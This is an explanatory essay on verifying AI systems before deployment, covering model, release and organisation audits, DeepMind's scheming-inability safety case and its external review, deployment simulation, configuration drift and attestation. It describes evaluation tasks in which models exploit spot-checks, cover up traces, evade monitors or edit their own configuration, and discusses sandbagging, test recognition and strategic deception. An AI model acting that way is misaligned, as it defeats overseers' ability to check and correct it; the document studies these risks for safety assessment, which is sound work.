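# What to verify before AI is deployed: models, releases or organisations

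## What can be verified before an AI system is deployed

AI assurance is the work of giving people grounds for confidence in an AI system that they did not build or cannot inspect for themselves. Those people might include a hospital choosing a product, an insurer, a regulator or a developer's own board. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines assurance broadly as the techniques, activities and processes for evaluating the expected properties of AI components and AI-enabled systems throughout their lifecycle. This definition leaves open whether the examiner should look at the model, each step by which a company changes or releases the model, or the company itself.

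The result of any examination consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of auditors who, in three weeks of testing through an API (the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model), found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This claim is much narrower than "this system is safe", because it covers only one kind of harm and the word "reliably" allows for occasional success. The evidence is three weeks of queries from outside. The finding holds only if the developer's documents are accurate, more skilful prompting would not bring out abilities that the auditors missed, and the company is still running the version they tested. Assumptions like these, which must stay true for the result to hold, are called validity conditions.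 If the company switches to a new version the following week, the finding still applies only to the old version, which is no longer in use.

The terms for this work overlap. An evaluation tests what a model or system can do or tends to do. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power a developer reports having used. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work that combines independent verification of a developer's claims with evaluation of its systems and practices against standards. Kim and colleagues, borrowing from accountancy, limit "audit" to a review of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind those outcomes. The same engagement could therefore have different names in the two papers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

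### Model, system, transition, organisation

A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers fixed by training. A system is that model as it runs, with its prompts, tools, filters, permissions and monitoring. The same weights can be used in many systems that behave quite differently. Brundage and colleagues list settings that alter behaviour without changing the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words), the filters on input and output, the routing of requests between several models, and access to tools or memory. Turning on one new tool or loosening a filter's threshold can change what a malicious user gets out of the system. When such changes happen after a test, they are called configuration drift. Strong controls can also keep a system low-risk even when the model inside it is worrying.

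Safety engineers draw a similar distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that they have traditionally assessed a system "downstream", in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems, tends to focus "upstream", on issues that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

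A transition is any step that changes a system, what it can access or who can use it. Examples include further training, giving the system the password to a database, and opening it to ten times as many people. A transition that makes a system available to a set of users is a deployment event, even if those users work for the developer. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own system, whether or not a public release follows.

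The organisation is the developer as a whole. An organisation-level assessment examines its governance, security, processes and all its systems, including those unknown to customers.

The unit of assurance, meaning the thing a claim is about, can be a system, a transition such as a release, or an organisation. The cyberattack finding is about a system. In another example from Brundage and colleagues, auditors confirm that a company followed its release gate (the checks a system must pass before launch) for one particular deployment, which is a claim about a transition. In a third, records of computing use show that the company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size. This claim is about the organisation, and testing a model could not support it.

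### Where the distinctions came from

Until about 2023 most work on AI auditing dealt with tools for a single purpose, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, where an auditor could hold the product up against the rules of its sector. Large language models fitted this badly, because one company trained them and many others adapted them to uses that the first company could not foresee. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed to split the work into three audits:

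- A governance audit examines the provider's procedures, incentives and quality management. It needs the deepest access, including premises, documents and staff.
- A model audit tests the model after initial training and before anyone adapts it. The paper suggests looking at performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily an attacker could extract the training data. Auditors need the model and its training data, but not the company's internal workings.
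- An application audit takes a product built on the model and asks whether its purpose is lawful and fits the uses that the provider allows, then follows its effects on people, before launch and after.

Each type of audit has gaps. A good score on a general truthfulness benchmark does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. A model audit can find skewed training data, but it cannot settle what counts as unjust discrimination, which varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. Governance audits address most kinds of harm only indirectly. Mökander and colleagues therefore argue that the audits work only when coordinated. In their scheme, the application audit checks an application against the provider's list of permitted uses and the model's documented limits, and only a governance audit can confirm that there is a plan for monitoring applications after launch. The scheme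 has no separate audit for the change from one version to the next. Brundage and colleagues, who build on layered audits of this kind among other work, add reviews triggered by a release, a major training run or a serious incident.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the model as the unit to verify. Their clearest example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment looks ordinary. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that drafted the email cannot see, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly in the systems that attacks must get through, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They also argue that red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) should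 give early warning of what attackers can now do, rather than test whether a model can be misused, since every model can be.

The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents or bias. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, where the output is wrong however it is used. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are close on this point. The phishing argument is hard to rebut when a harmful act and an innocent one require the same output, but it has less force when the question is whether a model can do something at all. A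 tester can investigate that without knowing any user's intentions, though added tools and better prompting may change the answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, later applied the point to regulation, arguing that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model and that regulation should centre on the companies that control them.

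### What sets off a check, and what it examines

Anyone who proposes a check has to decide what triggers it, what the examiner looks at, how long the result remains valid and who must act on it. These questions are easy to confuse, for example by assuming that any rule that mentions models is about models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish the trigger for a check or legal duty, meaning the fact that makes it apply, from the content of the duty. They sketch a possible statute covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. Its requirements could nonetheless reach the whole company, including its governance procedures and its precautions against sabotage by insiders, so an examiner might look only at staff vetting. This makes sense because examining a model cannot reveal some dangers. If a foreign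 adversary steals an algorithmic secret, for example, the test scores of the developer's models stay the same. Conversely, a company's spending on research (their illustration is $1 billion a year) could trigger a duty to publish an up-to-date account of how each of its public models should behave.

A threshold that triggers regulation has to be easy to measure and hard to dispute. This helps explain why, as Brundage and colleagues note, regulatory thresholds tend to use computing power, revenue or spending, though these are only proxies for what a system can do. An examiner needs to check whatever causes the risk. The common complaint that training compute is a crude measure of danger is therefore a fair objection to using it as a threshold, but it doesn't settle what a company above the threshold should have to show.

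How long a result holds depends on how fast the thing examined changes, whatever prompted the examination. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a manufacturer can usually do little to make a drug riskier once it has shipped, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A model that a developer hosts and keeps adjusting looks much more like the bank's product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and constant automated monitoring of settings and API behaviour. Each certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and route of deployment it covers, and would be suspended pending review if any of these changed materially, though the field has not yet agreed on what "materially" means.

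In the governance audits that Mökander and colleagues describe, auditors report to the provider's management and directors and may recommend changes, but the provider is responsible for making them. Other people may also need the findings. A firm that builds on the model has to know the model's limits before it settles on a use. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, the people who run mail filters are best placed to respond to a model's ability to write persuasive email, though they have no say over the model.

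### An invented developer

Larkfield is an invented AI company. Its flagship model powers a public chat assistant, with filters on what goes in and what comes out and a team that watches for abuse. Three customers have variants of the same model:

- A bank has one with further training on its own service transcripts.
- A drug company has one whose biology filter lets through questions that the public version turns away.
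- A manufacturer runs one in its own data centre, on a copy of the weights that Larkfield sent over.

Larkfield's engineers also use a coding agent, a system that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. It runs on a newer version of the model, without the public filters, and it can change the company's code and start training runs. Nobody outside the company has seen it. Brundage and colleagues describe frontier developers as keeping portfolios like this, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

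Suppose five things are wrong at Larkfield, an AI company, and three examiners arrive. The first tests the flagship model. The second checks each release against the company's release rules before it goes out. The third audits the organisation over several months, with access to documents and staff.

| What is wrong | Tester of the flagship model | Reviewer of each release | Auditor of the organisation |
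|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled prompting gets working attack code out of the flagship | Finds it, if the testers prompt as well as attackers do | Finds out only whether someone ran the tests and read the results | Learns how hard the company looks for such things, and may miss this one |
| The drug company's filter is looser than the setting Larkfield approved | Misses it | Finds it, if a customer variant counts as a release | Finds it, if the variant falls within the sample |
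| The coding agent can add its own code to Larkfield's software with no human review | Misses it | Misses it, if only launches to outside users count | Finds it, if internal tools are in scope |
| The manufacturer's data centre guards the weights poorly | Misses it | Finds it, if sending weights to a customer counts as a release | Finds it, if the security review extends to the customer's site |
| Abuse alerts from the public assistant pile up unread | Misses it | Confirms that monitoring is switched on | Finds it, from logs and interviews |

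An auditor of the organisation can verify the most before deployment, but most of the conclusions depend on assumptions. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from limited to very high, and even at the second level the auditors have to assume that the areas they sampled are representative. Good governance also doesn't guarantee that any one product is safe. Larkfield could have a careful board, a well-staffed safety team and honest records, and its flagship model could still produce attack code that nobody there had managed to elicit.

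The scope of a release reviewer's work depends almost entirely on how Larkfield defines "release". The definition determines whether the reviewer can examine the drug company's filter, the agent's permissions or the manufacturer's copy of the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a general definition can work. A strict one would require a full set of disclosures for every small tweak, and a looser one could easily miss the changes that matter.

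The model tester finds one fault in five, but it is the one the other two examiners are least able to find. A clean result on the flagship becomes misleading if Larkfield presents it as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call treating a part as the whole an abstraction error, and they call this kind portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the most visible system while a riskier one goes unexamined. Testing each of Larkfield's systems separately would help, but it could still miss risks that arise when systems are combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some, and observe that the two together could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone. Larkfield may already have such a pair, if anyone ever lets the coding agent send questions to the drug company's variant.

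## Testing a model and arguing from the results

A test shows what a model did on a particular set of tasks. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know whether it will cause serious harm in use. Developers argue from the test results to a conclusion about harm, and that argument can fail at several points even when the tests are good.

### From a harm to a conclusion

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives enough detail to follow the reasoning for one harm, cyberattacks:

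1. Choose a harm. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and attacks on national infrastructure.
2. Choose a capability that the harm requires. Google divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could automate. This work informs what Google calls a critical capability level, the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to bring about severe harm.
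3. Build proxy tests, meaning tasks that stand in for the real activity. Google used hacking challenges pitched at an experienced professional.
4. Draw out the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro tools for running code and searching the web, and let it attempt each challenge 75 times. One success was enough.
5. Set a threshold. Google uses an alert threshold, meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.
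6. Infer whether the model is safe enough. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It met the alert threshold. Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level, and kept extra safeguards in place as a precaution.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the capability levels as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. This inference assumes that any model able to cause the harm has the capability, and that any model with the capability would pass the tests. If both assumptions hold, a model that fails the tests cannot cause the harm. Running the tests does not establish either assumption. The first comes from threat modelling, which means working out how the harm would come about. The second depends on the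 design of the tests and the effort put into eliciting the capability.

Google acknowledges that these links can be weak. In biology, where much depends on practical laboratory skill, it calls model evaluations "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm". It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, which compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The trial used an earlier version of Gemini.

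### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined it line by line in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

The harm was severe damage caused covertly by a misaligned model, meaning one whose objectives differ from what its developer intended. Researchers call this scheming. DeepMind considered three ways a model used inside the company might cause such damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering people into bad decisions.

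DeepMind argued that to succeed, a model would need situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs) and stealth (the ability to get round basic oversight). Basic situational awareness would be enough, but the model's stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans. DeepMind based this high bar on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be about as skilled as those exceptions.

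If severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the model has no bad objectives, which is much harder.

There were five proxy tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that must close as many tickets as possible. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system spot-checks the agent's work and penalises violations, so an agent scores highest by working out how the checks operate and exploiting them. In one situational awareness test, a configuration file limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, and the task requires more. The agent can succeed only by finding the limit and changing its own configuration.

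DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth scores with those of people who attempted the same tasks, and set a pass rate for situational awareness. The model scored below both the human baseline and the pass rate, and DeepMind concluded that it was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. DeepMind added that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

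### How the reviewers graded the evidence

The six members of the review team each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

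Each team member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The team then split the work. Members checked the argument claim by claim for defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that could undermine a step. They also mapped the system, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset any author's tendency to look for confirmation. Many of the problems they later documented were visible on the first reading. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

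To weigh the test results, they asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. For evidence E and claim C, this ratio is P(E | C) / P(E | not C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and that a model with it would still fail 60% of the time, because the tasks didn't suit it or it deliberately underperformed. The ratio for a failure is then about 1.6, so someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks dangerous stealth should be only about 61% confident after seeing it fail.

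Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing numbers of this sort, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
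| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tests, but weak support to the claims a deployment decision would depend on.

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model has to carry out a cover-up from start to finish, including altering or deleting the traces. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. A highly stealthy model should do well on both, so failure is evidence that a model is not highly stealthy. Failure at the customer support task is harder to interpret, since poor planning would produce the same score. The reviewers thought the remaining two tests, if anything, counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

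Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depend on the agent discovering that it must edit a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involve fixing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it gives up early or uses tools badly, which reveals little about its awareness.

Overlap of this kind is common among AI tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a way to predict a new model's benchmark scores from a few of its other scores and the records of older models. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 22.9% with one known score, 11.8% with five and 5.1% with ten. When ten scores predict the others this closely, more tests of the same sort add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

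### What the case left open

DeepMind's main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if misaligned. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether X meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and scaffold (the software that lets a model act over many steps). They mapped a realistic internal system with eleven components, including access rules, monitors, logs and the people who assign and approve work. By their reading, DeepMind had tested one of the eleven, the language model.

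The other components can make up for what the model lacks. A prompt or a stored memory can supply facts about the setting that the model would otherwise have to work out. A long series of file reads and configuration changes can add up to privileged access even though no single step looks suspicious, so the model needs less stealth of its own. The reviewers therefore thought DeepMind should have to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one.

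The situational awareness tests run the model as an agent on a Linux machine, and Google used a scaffold when it repeated them on Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewers therefore overstate the point a little when they describe the tests as covering only the language model. But a test scaffold may differ a good deal from the one engineers use every day, and configuration drift can widen the gap later.

Y was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The difference matters because an error that reaches billions of phones is much more serious than one that stays inside a research group.

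The reviewers' first counter-case concerns the use of test results to prove inability. Apart from the narrowness of the tests, its main complaint is that DeepMind could not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model may be holding back, a failed test gives only a lower limit on what it can do. Sandbagging on a test of situational awareness also takes some situational awareness, so anyone who trusts the failure has already assumed part of the conclusion. DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a weakness of its own case but included no method for detecting it.

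Google went further with Gemini 3 Pro six months later. It ran automated checks for sandbagging, and staff read samples of the transcripts. In some of these, the model's written reasoning referred to being in an artificial environment, but Google found no example of sandbagging. This is reassuring to the extent that the written reasoning faithfully records what produced the behaviour. By Google's metrics, 99.98% of transcripts were comprehensible, but comprehensible reasoning can still omit part of what led the model to act as it did.

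The second counter-case is about human oversight, on which the high bar for stealth depends. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who can shut it down. Its claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm rests on little more than the analogy with employees. The reviewers counter this claim with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

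These examples refute DeepMind's claim as worded, but they count less against the argument it seems to have intended, which was about deliberate, covert sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which they supplied because DeepMind gave none. Under that definition, a single incident must cause more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The differences between software and staff are a more serious problem. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. If AI also helps to write the monitors and logging tools, it could sabotage the oversight itself. DeepMind had noted several of these differences but had not resolved them.

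There was also no proper expiry date. DeepMind limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but tied this to nothing measurable. Barrett and colleagues wanted it to state which events would end its validity, such as a new version, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. They had a particular reason to worry, since planning, creativity and a grasp of context make an agent more useful to customers and also contribute to stealth and situational awareness. The developer was therefore working to build the very abilities whose absence made the model safe. (A third counter-case, on relying on assurance of the product alone, concerns the organisation.)

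Results from later models partly show how long the conclusion held. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google found no consistent improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its tests of AI research ability and misalignment, with few details, but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the critical levels. The conclusion therefore seems to have held beyond its four months on DeepMind's own tests, though the margin may be shrinking.

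### A research paper or a release decision

Most of the reviewers' criticisms assume that the safety case was meant to justify a deployment, but the reviewers were unsure that it was. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case. But the version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* that the reviewers used, published in September 2025, describes its critical levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and sets no rule for how much risk to accept at those levels. The timing also leaves the safety case's purpose unclear. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without the safety report it had promised at the White House in 2023. The safety case appeared only in May. DeepMind may well have run the tests earlier, but outsiders had no argument to examine when the model was first released.

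If the paper was a research exercise, it is unfair to fault it for lacking a hazard log or a numerical target for risk. DeepMind also deserves credit for publishing both the argument and the tests, which made the criticism possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted the high level of detail and the focus on what models can do rather than what they tend to do. DeepMind had already named about half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. Barrett and colleagues call the case unusually explicit for the field and regard its gaps as typical. They also worry that their critique might discourage other companies from publishing.

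By November 2025, however, Google was applying that year's inference to a model it was releasing, Gemini 3 Pro. External testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The report containing their reply still set no acceptance criteria for the tests.

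Google has since moved towards safeguards. Its 2026 framework makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and Google's defences as well as the model's abilities. Google DeepMind announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and describes monitoring the model's reasoning and actions and stopping it when necessary.

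*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach. It reworks DeepMind's case to rely mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards. Many defeaters that would undermine an argument from inability alone then matter less, and the paper says there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch. Somebody must then show that the safeguards work, which cannot be done by testing the model alone.

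### From test results to behaviour in use

Model tests nonetheless provide direct, repeatable evidence about a particular model, which no other check can. DeepMind's tests are public, so a sceptic with access to the model can rerun them, and the developer can run them again on the next version. Comparing results over time still takes care. Google warns that its cyber scores for different generations are not strictly comparable, because newer models had more tools and longer runs.

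Until recently, people could largely only guess how well such evidence predicts a model's behaviour after release. The best data come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

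In 84% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test set consists of prompts that had previously caused trouble, and covers only disallowed content. On the categories that both methods could address, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time and those from the usual test set 54%, little better than chance. A set of difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but it seems to be a poor guide to whether misbehaviour will become more common.

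The simulation has limits even for this purpose. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many of them barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect copy their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

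Their findings are also relevant to sandbagging. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, but these results make it hard to assume that a capable model cannot tell a test from real use.

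Outside examiners do not usually have access to a developer's traffic. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, 63.9% of their predictions about which of two models would behave better were still correct. Their typical error in estimating rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

All of this concerns fairly common misbehaviour in chat, whereas the DeepMind case was about a rare catastrophe. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%. Old conversations may also give a model no chance to misuse a tool that did not exist at the time.

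Barrett and colleagues make the same point using safety engineering, where a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

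## Matching the tested model to the running system

A company that completed three billion clean trials would know a great deal about the version it tested, but its customers use whatever its servers are running that day. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, rogue employees or a bad update changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok on X three times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as reasons to keep checking a service after release. Testing the weights beforehand would have revealed neither problem, because both arose in the software and settings around the model.

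### What can change while the weights stay the same

Larkfield, the invented company, could make every change below without touching the weights of its flagship model.

| Part | Change | What the change may invalidate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An engineer deletes a line about not recommending drug doses | Results on medical advice |
| Tools | The assistant gets a browser that can fill in forms | Any finding that assumed it could only produce text |
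| Memory | The assistant starts keeping notes between conversations | Tests in which every conversation began from nothing |
| Filters | The score needed to block a chemistry question rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | The share of dangerous requests blocked |
| Routing | At busy times, a third of requests go to a smaller model | Every result, for those requests |
| Monitoring threshold | Staff review conversations that score above 0.9, where they used to review those above 0.8 | Estimates of how soon anyone would notice an attacker |

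The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text from them, can also affect test results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on five engines and compared the results with those from a standard reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and always selected the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. The model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

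Most of the differences were much smaller, and without Ollama the gap on the mathematics problems would have been about five points. Pape and colleagues trace the variation partly to default settings that users can correct and partly to tiny numerical differences. If rounding changes which token ranks highest early in an answer, the rest of the answer can change too. A developer that tests on one engine and serves customers on another may therefore unintentionally offer a somewhat different system from the one it tested.

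### Safe parts in an unsafe system

A system can be unsafe even when all its parts are safe (safety is not "compositional"). Suppose Larkfield tests a filter that reads one message at a time and blocks requests for attack code. It also tests the assistant's new memory, which stores notes accurately and never shows one user's notes to another. Both pass. When they run together, a user can ask for the code in ten harmless-looking pieces over ten days, then tell the assistant to combine its notes. The filter misses this because no single message looks like a request for attack code.

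A risky model can also be part of a safe system. For example, the flagship might write attack code for anyone who asks skilfully, while an accounting firm uses it to sort invoices. The firm's software discards any answer other than six category labels, so nobody can get attack code through the system, though the model may still misfile invoices. The protection depends entirely on this filter and disappears if someone adds a box for free-text comments.

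Sometimes the parts that interact run at different times. Barrett and colleagues, in their review of DeepMind's safety case, describe "precursor" pathways, in which a model now in use weakens a company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The earlier model need not be malicious, since staff may come to rely on it too much. Tests of either model alone could miss this risk. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance.

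Testing the whole system as customers will use it is much better than testing the parts, but a system can have a great many configurations. Ten settings with two options each allow 1,024, and many settings have more than two. Testers examine a few configurations and then have to argue that the results carry over to the others.

### How long a result survives

Small risks add up as a system changes. Suppose each change has an independent chance *p* of invalidating a test result. The result then remains valid after *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the result has a 78% chance of remaining valid after 12 changes and a 36% chance after 50. By the 35th change, it is more likely to be invalid than valid.

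Real changes are not independent. Larkfield's memory and a looser filter might each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and a move to a new data centre might alter twenty settings at once. If each of 50 changes carries a 2% risk of invalidating the test result, the chance that the result still holds after all of them can be anywhere from zero to 98%, depending on how the risks are related. It is 98% if one hidden weakness determines whether all 50 changes do damage or none does. It is zero if the damaging changes never coincide, so that exactly one of the 50 always invalidates the result.

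Changes also differ in risk. Letting an agent edit the company's code is usually much riskier than correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt. Suppose 49 changes each have a 0.1% chance of invalidating a test result, and one has a 30% chance. The result then has a 67% chance of still being valid after all 50 changes. Retesting after the risky one would leave a risk of only about 5% from the rest. A good rule for choosing which changes to review could therefore be more useful than a limit on the number of changes.

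Researchers have started to measure how often hosted models change, but not how often a change invalidates a safety result. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year if that pace continued.

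For one of those eight, the provider's public changelog confirmed the cause. Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, so a safety test of the old model no longer applied to that endpoint. Both studies tested only the very start of a model's output and could not have detected, for example, a change to a monitoring threshold, so these figures probably understate how often whole systems change.

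### Version records and hashes

The simplest way to match a test to a running system is to record exactly what the testers ran, including the weights, the inference engine, the prompts and every setting. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file of any size, makes this record precise. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives it too. If the weights on a server produce the hash that an auditor recorded at the time of the test, they are the weights the auditor tested. Calculating the hash takes little compute, even for a large model.

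Comparing hashes works best for someone who holds the model file. The manufacturer that runs Larkfield's model in its own data centre can hash its copy and compare the result with the auditor's record. The bank, which sends its questions to Larkfield's servers, never sees the weights and has to trust what Larkfield tells it. Even an accurate hash from Larkfield would show only which file is on the disk, and another model might be answering the bank's questions.

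A hash is also a poor guide to whether a difference matters. Providers often quantise a model, or round its weights to save memory, which completely changes the file's hash even though the model may behave almost as before. Deleting an important line from the system prompt, however, doesn't change the hash of the weights. The record therefore has to cover everything around the model as well, but in practice it usually covers much less. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely reported even which inference engine they had used.

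### Attestation by secure hardware

Special hardware can link the record to the answers. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software loaded into the environment and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can then check the signature with the chipmaker's help.

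Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used it to build a prototype that works as follows:

1. The developer sends its weights to the secure environment in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The environment hashes everything, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
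3. When the service goes live, another secure environment hashes the weights loaded into it and shuts down if they do not match the log.
4. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

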